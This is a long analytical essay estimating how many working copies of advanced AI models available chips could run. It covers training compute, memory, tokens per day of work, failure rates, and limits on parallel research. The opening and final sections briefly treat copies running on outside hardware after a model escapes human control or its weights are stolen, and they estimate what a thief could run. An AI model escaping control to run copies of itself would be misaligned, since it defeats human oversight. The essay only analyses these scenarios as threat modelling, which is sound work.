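The main objection in the comments was to the essay's starting point, because a developer with a working AGI wouldn't be limited to the chips that trained it. The developer could earn more from each chip than other customers could, outbid them for cloud capacity, and use the profits to rent more. If someone stole the model, or if it escaped human control, copies could also run on other people's hardware. The commenter argued that, for most purposes, the useful number is how many AGIs could run on most of the world's chips.

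The essay had argued that rival developers would bid for the same chips and that a government project might refuse to use outside hardware for security reasons. The commenter replied that rivalry doesn't reduce the total, since the chips run AGIs whoever buys them. Another reader defended the narrower question. Cloud companies have contracts with existing customers, and it takes time to turn an AGI into revenue, so the first round of buying might add only a small fraction to the total. Everyone seemed to accept that the developer would have only its own chips for some period, but they disagreed about how long that period would last and whether anything important would happen during it.

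Developers can rent plenty of other hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, though their share may grow a lot within a few years. A developer can also add capacity quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, expensive short-term purchases helped raise Anthropic's compute spending by more than 75% from the previous quarter, without any revenue from AGI.

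80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that if current models could do the work of a mid-level engineer, the chips already in data centres could do the work of millions of engineers. That is fewer than Aschenbrenner estimates for one company's future fleet, probably because 80,000 Hours allows much more computation for each engineer.

A developer may also have less hardware for copies than the formula assumes. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* asks where the next model would be trained if millions of copies of the current one were occupying the training cluster. This matters most in forecasts where the copies build better AI, because they would need those chips for experiments and training runs. The article's extremely rough guess is that a laboratory uses 60% of its compute to serve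 customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. Aschenbrenner partly addresses this problem by reserving half the chips, but Davidson's estimate of 300,000 copies and Karnofsky's of 300 million assume that copies use all the hardware.

Final training runs now use such a small part of a large developer's chips that the size of one run's hardware is a poor guide to either the minimum or the maximum number of copies the developer could run. Vladimir Nesov's revised guess is that Anthropic trained the Claude Opus 4 series on the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s. Epoch AI's middle estimate for all the chips Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 is 48 times that. Even a tenth of those chips could run nearly five times as many copies of a new model as the hardware that trained it.

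### Do copies grow tenfold with each generation?

Davidson expected that the hardware used to train GPT-5 could run 3 million copies of it, and that GPT-6's could run 30 million. He assumed that each generation would have ten times the parameters of the last and train on ten times the data. Training compute would then rise 100-fold and the compute needed per token tenfold, so if training took equally long, the hardware could run ten times as many copies. The short formula gives the same tenfold increase from the number of training tokens alone.

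The arithmetic is sound, but developers didn't follow that path. From Davidson's starting point, GPT-5 would have needed 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whose cluster could have delivered at most about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP at typical utilisation. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. His colleague Sam McCandlish says in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that many took far less.

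Parameters didn't grow tenfold either. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* attributes the shrinkage partly to overtraining and partly to distillation, and suggests that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models. For a given amount of training compute, a smaller model trained on more text means more copies. If the length of the run stays the same,

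copies ∝ √(training compute × training tokens per parameter).

Raising training compute from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to 10^26 multiplies the number of copies by 2.2. Raising the number of tokens per parameter from 20 to 60, Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 series, multiplies it by another 1.7. Together, these changes increase the number of copies a little under fourfold in more than three years.

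The next table applies the short formula to training runs whose token counts and durations are known or estimated. The figures assume 10 tokens a second and do not include the utilisation correction. The duration of the Claude run is an assumption.

| Training run | Training tokens | Days | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Davidson's inputs | 10 trillion | 115 | 0.30 million |
| GPT-5, Davidson's forecast | 100 trillion | 115 | 3.0 million |
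| GPT-6, Davidson's forecast | 1,000 trillion | 115 | 30 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 54 | 0.95 million |
| Claude Opus 4 series, Nesov's guess | 27 trillion | 100 | 0.94 million |
| Beam | 23.8 trillion | 21.9 | 3.8 million |

Before Kaplan's disclosure, Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 series was trained on 78 trillion tokens, which would have given 2.7 million copies, close to the forecast for GPT-5. OpenAI hasn't published the number of tokens used to train GPT-5. One outside guess is 114 trillion, which would give slightly more copies than forecast, but little evidence supports it.

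Beam reaches the forecast for GPT-5 on only 6,144 chips, but not in the way Davidson expected. It trained on 2.4 times as many tokens as his figure for GPT-4, and its pre-training was more than 5 times as fast. The speed came from newer chips and from having only 23 billion active parameters. Beam is also much smaller than the leading closed models, so its 3.8 million copies aren't the successors to GPT-4 that Davidson had in mind.

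The hardware for the largest runs has grown faster than Anthropic's training compute suggests. According to *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, the raw compute of the largest training systems has grown about 12-fold every two years since 2022. If developers used all of it and increased parameters and data together, the number of copies would grow about 3.5-fold every two years, and a tenfold rise would take nearly four years. If they kept the model the same size, the number would grow 12-fold in two years. Davidson's tenfold steps could therefore still fairly describe what the largest clusters allow, as long as a "generation" means 100 times more training compute rather than a new version number.

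Davidson's forecast of around 30 million copies for GPT-6 looks much more accurate when compared with what a developer's whole fleet could run. If 25,000 H100s can run 0.94 million copies of a model like Claude Opus 4, the chips Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 could run about 45 million, or 22 million at half the utilisation. But that fleet is 48 times the hardware of one training run, and using all of it to run copies would leave no chips for research.

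## From copies on paper to working agents

By the copies formula, the chips Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 could run 45 million copies of a model like Claude Opus 4. The formula counts each stream of text at 10 tokens a second as one copy, but a working agent keeps a long history in memory, often uses far more tokens on a job than a person would, and sometimes fails. Adjusting for these differences lowers the estimate to less than a million working agents.

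### Memory and measured speed

Chips running a model need memory for its weights and for the stored results of every conversation in progress. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates both amounts for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The weights take 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. The stored results take about 35 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens needs 0.28 gigabytes and one of 128,000 tokens needs 4.5 gigabytes.

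A rack of 72 GB300 chips has 20.7 terabytes of memory. After the weights are loaded, it has room for about 1,000 short conversations per chip, or about 60 long ones, but the chips can't serve nearly that many at a useful speed. Epoch AI estimated the combined output of the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, if all of them ran Kimi K2.6. The last column divides each chip's output by 35 tokens a second, roughly the slowest speed that users accept.

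| Input per request, tokens | Output of all the chips, tokens per second | Output per chip | Streams per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 5,900 | 170 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 1,800 | 50 |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 150 | 4 |

These figures are based partly on measurements. Epoch AI first calculated the output from the chips' advertised speeds, then compared it with 111 recorded runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same design. The calculation fit the runs best when it assumed that chips reach 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed but only 30% of their advertised memory speed. These lower speeds cut the estimate for a GB200 rack handling short requests from over 600,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

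The last row is too pessimistic for most agents. Epoch AI treated every request as new, so the chips had to process all 128,000 input tokens to write 1,000. When an agent returns to the same session, most of its history is already in the cache. For long sessions, a chip can probably serve somewhere between 4 streams, the number it can serve without caching, and 60, the number that fit in its memory.

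AgentPerf, a newer benchmark, measures this more directly. According to Nvidia, it replays recorded coding sessions, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, and counts how many a system can sustain without breaking limits on speed and delay. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a GB300 sustained 57.5 agents and the older H200 only 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. Memory probably explains much of the gap. V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take at least 0.8 terabytes at four bits each, and a server with eight H200s has 1.1 terabytes, which leaves little for the agents' histories.

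### Tokens per hour of work

The next correction accounts for how much text an agent needs to do what a person does in an hour. One approach is to count a person's thoughts as tokens. Epoch AI assumes that people think at 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. This approach also assumes that a model's token accomplishes as much work as a person's.

The alternative is to count the tokens a model uses to finish a task. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has software tasks with known human completion times. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a working day. The geometric mean of the working-day range is about 2.5 million tokens, ten times the figure based on thinking speed. The gap depends on the kind of work and can reverse, as in translation, where GPT-5 uses far fewer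 tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

People who use AI at work use similar amounts. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees averaged about a million output tokens each per day in one month, and the $300 daily limit reported for some Apple engineers would buy about 5 million from Claude Opus 4.7. But those tokens help people who are also working, so we can't infer much from these figures about how many tokens it would take to replace a person.

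### Failed attempts

An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts per finished task on average, and so uses twice the tokens. If a program can recognise failures, no further correction is needed. If a person has to check the work, the checking can matter more than the tokens. Suppose the task would take a person an hour and each of the agent's attempts takes 15 minutes to check. Each finished task then requires an average of 30 minutes of checking, so the agent saves half an hour instead of an hour.

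Errors also build up over longer jobs. If a project has five stages and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it gets the whole project right only about a third of the time unless someone catches the mistakes. The best current models still have this problem. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models tried real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

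### Compute kept for experiments

AI copies that work as researchers also need chips for their experiments. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, describes how a leading company might divide its compute in late 2027. Running the AI researchers takes 6%, their experiments 35%, synthetic data 22%, training runs 20%, customers 13% and monitoring 4%. Dean keeps the researchers' share at 6% because more of them would have too few chips for experiments. With 15 million H100-equivalents in total and 600,000 copies, the 35% share provides nearly nine H100-equivalents per copy for experiments.

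Dean describes this division as a best guess. It applies to AI research, but an agent that answers customers' questions needs no experiments.

The table below applies all the corrections to Anthropic's 45 million copies. The context correction uses the difference between Kimi K2.6's output at 8,000 and 25,000 input tokens, and the last two rows use round numbers.

| Correction | Number left |
|---|---|
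| Copies at 10 tokens a second, all chips | 45 million |
| Chips reach half their training utilisation | 22 million |
| Contexts of 25,000 tokens instead of 8,000 | 6.8 million |
| A day's work takes 2.5 million tokens | 2.3 million |
| Half of the attempts succeed | 1.2 million |
| Half of the chips stay in research and training | 0.6 million |

Any of these factors could be wrong by a factor of two or three, and the tokens per day's work by more. They also overlap a little, since long contexts are one reason for low utilisation. Even so, the number of useful workers is very unlikely to be anywhere near 45 million.

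### OpenAI's digital workers in 2025

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that AI could already do, with a 90% range of 400,000 to around 300 million.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily tokens in two ways, first from its computing capacity and then from its usage. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or 480,000, for inference. At 5% to 30% utilisation, those chips could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. For the usage estimate, ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for developers' use, that makes 20 trillion tokens. The combined estimate was 19 trillion.

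Dividing by the 240,000 tokens a person thinks in a day gives 80 million workers, while the estimate based on the METR tasks is 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods, but its median of 7 million is close to what the METR tasks alone would give. The thinking-speed method mostly raises the top of the range.

If each worker needs 10^15 FLOP per second, as the brain method assumes, OpenAI's inference chips would support only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI says this is about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but the 7 million figure is only 70 times as large.

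The hardware has grown since. If each chip still ran the same number of workers, and OpenAI used half of its chips for inference, it could have run about 13 million workers by the end of 2025.

### A million fast copies

Dean forecast in the summary that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times human thinking speed. The detailed tables give lower figures of 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, on hardware with the arithmetic speed of a million H100s. Dean takes human thought to be 10 words a second, so 430 tokens a second is 32 times human speed. Multiplying copies by speed gives the equivalent of 50 million copies thinking at human speed in the summary and 19 million in the tables.

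The forecast gives memory more attention than most forecasts do. Dean imagines a specialised inference chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory and 200 times an H100's memory speed. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes, and most of the rest holds the histories of 440 copies, at 25 gigabytes each. A thousand such chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. For more speed, an operator could instead spread each instance of the model over ten chips and run only 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but total output would fall to about a fifteenth.

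Dean's histories take up a lot of memory by current standards. Kimi K2.6 needs 0.7 gigabytes for a history of 20,000 tokens, so memory might limit the number of copies less than Dean expected. The chip supply has so far followed the forecast. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, with the leading company using 9% of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts sales by then at roughly 20 million, and OpenAI was using about 9% of that number. The assumption that a model shrunk to 2 trillion parameters would be superintelligent is harder to defend.

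### Agents on the memory shipped through 2027

The newest estimate, from Epoch AI, covers the whole industry. *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models. An agent here is one continuously running session, such as a coding agent at work.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises the method. High-bandwidth memory is the scarcest part of an AI chip, so Epoch AI projected how much of it manufacturers would ship from 2025 to 2027, converted that into a number of GB300-equivalents, and multiplied by the number of agents each one could run. People work about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so agents running nonstop would supply the hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run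 1.9 billion agents.

The summary doesn't state the number of chips, but it can be roughly estimated. If the V4 Pro figure is based on AgentPerf's 57.5 agents per GB300, the hardware is about 33 million GB300s, or 80 million H100-equivalents. Each frontier agent would then use between a fifth of a GB300 and a full GB300, at least 11 times as much hardware as an agent running V4 Pro.

Some of these chips may not be used to run agents, and some may not yet be installed in a data centre at the end of 2027. Li and Bye also doubt that there will be enough demand. If only 20% of the compute served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. But if the leading developers' revenue continued its fivefold growth, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

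### The three estimates on one scale

The three headline numbers count different things: workers on an eight-hour day, copies running at 50 times human speed, and sessions that never stop. Converting them to tokens makes them comparable. The next table counts 2.5 million tokens as a day's work and assumes that the agents in the 2026 estimate write 35 tokens a second without a break. That assumption is generous, because real agents spend time waiting for tools.

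| Estimate | Chips running copies, H100-equivalents | Tokens per day | Full-time workers | Workers per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 0.48 million | 19 trillion | 7.6 million | 16 |
| AI 2027, from the tables | 1 million | 22 trillion | 9 million | 9 |
| AI 2027, from the summary | 1 million | 58 trillion | 23 million | 23 |
| Shipped through 2027, low | 80 million | 100 trillion | 40 million | 0.5 |
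| Shipped through 2027, high | 80 million | 520 trillion | 210 million | 2.6 |

The 2026 estimate gives the most workers because it includes about 170 times as many chips as the OpenAI estimate, but it gives 6 to 30 times fewer workers per chip. Much of that gap probably comes from the difference in workload. The OpenAI estimate is based on arithmetic and on chat messages of a few thousand tokens, while the 2026 estimate is for that year's most capable models working through long sessions. The 2026 per-chip numbers are therefore the better guide for agents.

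The scale doesn't account for model quality. The figure of 2.5 million tokens is for GPT-5 on software tasks, and a better model might need fewer tokens for the same work or do work that GPT-5 couldn't do at all. Dean's copies are supposed to be superintelligent, so counting them as 9 or 23 million ordinary workers leaves out most of what the forecast is about.

### Capacity grows faster than chip counts suggest

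H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, so they are a poor unit for counting agents. A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s and an H200 counts as one, but in AgentPerf the GB300 ran 41 times as many agents as the H200. Spreading the model over more H200s would reduce that advantage, but a large difference would very likely remain.

The same effect appears in the world totals. Using Epoch AI's new Inference Performance Index, Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew only 2.6-fold. At those rates, the number of agents that the world's chips can run would grow 21-fold in two years, and compute 7-fold. A projection of the number of agents from chip counts alone would then be too low by a factor of three, even with no improvement in the models.

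Demand may be growing even faster than capacity. In May, Epoch AI expected capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size, while Google's token traffic and an estimate of all providers' traffic were both growing about tenfold. Those tokens come from models of many sizes, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. If demand does grow faster than supply, agents will become more expensive to run on large models, and people will be able to afford fewer of them than would fit on the chips.

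### Will the first highly capable systems be scarce?

Most estimates of the number of copies assume that a highly capable system costs about as much per hour as today's models. A system that gets its ability from long reasoning at run time would cost much more. Ord points out in the GovAI report that each copy would need more compute, so the developer could run fewer at once. If the first human-level system needs 100 times as much inference compute, a data centre that could have run a million copies could run only 10,000.

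*Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, a LessWrong essay, illustrates the argument with an estimate. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute in 2024, or $570,000 an hour. If spending tripled every year, a leading developer would have $15 million an hour after three years. Suppose a top human expert costs $300 an hour, and the first AI to match one costs ten times as much. The developer could then run 5,000 of these AIs at once. Each would work about four hours for every hour a person works, so together they would do the work of 20,000 human experts. Earlier estimates had been in the tens or hundreds of millions.

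The spending forecast looks about right so far. It implies $5.1 million an hour in 2026, and OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion that year, or $5.7 million an hour. The argument depends more on the assumption that AI costs ten times as much as a human expert. At $10 per million output tokens, $3,000 buys 300 million tokens, at least 300 times what GPT-5 used for an hour of work on METR's tasks. On those tasks, AI already does for $1 to $10 what an engineer does for $50 to $100. The argument is therefore about work at the limit of what a model can do, where it may have to try many approaches before one succeeds.

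A developer whose expert-level AI systems are expensive to run might choose not to run them. The essay notes that the same compute could be used for many more tasks at a lower level of ability, and that this might be worth more.

The usual reply is that the scarcity won't last. The essay itself projects that the number of human equivalents will grow more than 20-fold a year, based on GPT-4o mini, which came out about a year and a half after GPT-4, was about 100 times cheaper and was perhaps as capable. That example is favourable compared with other estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. In September 2026, Epoch AI measured a fall of 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games.

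If prices fell at Epoch AI's rate and spending kept tripling every year, the number of experts would grow 39-fold a year, going from 20,000 to a million in about 13 months. If prices fell 5-fold a year instead, it would take 17 months.

In the discussion under the essay, the author guessed that the scarcity might last three months or less. Recent trends don't support that, because they would raise 20,000 to only about 50,000 in three months. A much faster change would require the AI experts to speed up research on their own efficiency, which is possible but is also what many of these estimates are meant to predict.

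One commenter argued that the scarcity would hardly matter if it lasted only three months. The author disagreed because, by the time expert-level AI is cheap, the developer can pay the old price for a system far better than an expert. Abundant expert-level AI would then arrive together with a few superhuman systems, and the combination could be more dangerous than either alone.

### Why a million workers don't do a million times the work

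If a factory doubles its workers, machines and materials, it can make twice as many goods. Research differs because a discovery is no more valuable if two teams make it. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that more researchers help only as far as someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

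Some steps have to wait for others. An experiment may depend on the result of the last one, and a training run is a long chain of calculations. If such steps make up a tenth of a project, no number of workers can finish it in less than a tenth of the time one worker would need. With 100 workers the project goes about nine times as fast, and with 1,000 it goes about ten times as fast.

The rest of the work needs coordination, because a million AI researchers have to find a million plans worth trying and learn from each other's results. Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

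AI researchers also have advantages, since new copies start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can exchange code and experiment logs. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time gain from replacing human researchers, followed by a limit that rises only as the tools for working in parallel improve. The limit never matters if those tools improve as fast as the number of researchers grows. If they improve too slowly, automation speeds up progress but doesn't keep accelerating it.

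Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, because economists have hardly studied the question. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and watching for the point where extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

This matters most for claims about AI research. Research wouldn't necessarily go 700 times as fast with Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers, even though they would be 700 times the roughly 10,000 people employed at the leading AI companies. In customer service, one conversation rarely depends on another, so output should grow much more nearly in proportion to the number of workers. Fast copies also help with work that has to happen in sequence, which is a reason to accept the loss of total output in Dean's example, but they can't shorten an experiment that has to run on a chip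 for a week.

### What a holder of the weights could run

Someone who downloads an open-weight model, or steals a closed one, still needs chips to run it. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a good example because its size and training data are public. The table takes the number of agents per chip from AgentPerf and uses the late-November rental price of $10.85 an hour for a B300. The worker count assumes that each agent runs at 20 tokens a second (the slower of the two speeds Nvidia reports for the benchmark), that a day's work takes 2.5 million tokens, and that the success rate is one half.

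| Accelerators | Agents on H200s | Agents on GB300s | Full-time workers on GB300s | Monthly rent for GB300s | Rent ÷ cost of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 | up to 460 | up to 160 | $63,000 | 0.0006 |
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 57,500 | 20,000 | $7.9 million | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 140,000 | 5.75 million | 2 million | $790 million | 8 |

The last column compares the rent with the cost of pre-training V4 Pro on the same chips. By the training rule, pre-training a model with 49 billion active parameters on 32 trillion tokens takes 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. At the efficiency of Beam's pre-training, that is 9.1 million GB300-hours, or about $100 million at the same rent. A holder with 1,000 chips would take about a year to spend that much on rent, and one with 100,000 chips would take four days. These times don't depend on the rental price, because the same price is used to calculate the pre-training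 cost. Including post-training and research would probably make the cost that the holder avoids several times larger.

The figures for eight GB300s are upper limits because Nvidia measured a rack of 72, where the weights take up a small part of the memory. On eight chips, the weights take up at least a third. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Nvidia, would need 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter, so it wouldn't fit on a server of eight H200s.

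A stolen frontier model would be much more expensive to run. If a GB300 supports only 1 to 5 of its agents, as the 2026 estimate seems to imply, eight chips run 8 to 40 agents, and each agent costs $1,500 to $7,900 a month instead of about $140. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that scaling up inference at run time makes open weights, and the security of closed weights, less important. The table supports this for a thief who wants a large workforce, but supports it less for one who needs only a few good agents, since a small business could afford eight chips.

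A larger holder would have to obtain the chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, assuming that chips enter use one quarter after they are sold. The next table compares the three holders with Epoch AI's middle estimates for the leading developers.

| User | H100-equivalents | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of 8 GB300s | 20 | 0.0001% |
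| Holder of 1,000 GB300s | 2,500 | 0.02% |
| Holder of 100,000 GB300s | 250,000 | 1.6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 6% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 10% |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 11% |
| All five developers | 6,127,000 | 38% |

If chips take two quarters to come into use, only about 12 million were operating, and the five developers had roughly half of them. Either way, much of the hardware was used elsewhere, including by cloud companies and smaller developers, and for recommendation systems at Google and Meta.

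Renting a large block of computing power isn't easy. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a SpaceX data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second one. That is at most $50,000 per H100-equivalent a year, compared with $38,000 at the rent in the table. Few thieves could pay that much, and a buyer of that size would be easy to notice.

The share left for others may also shrink. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's computing power and keep growing a third faster than the total. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.
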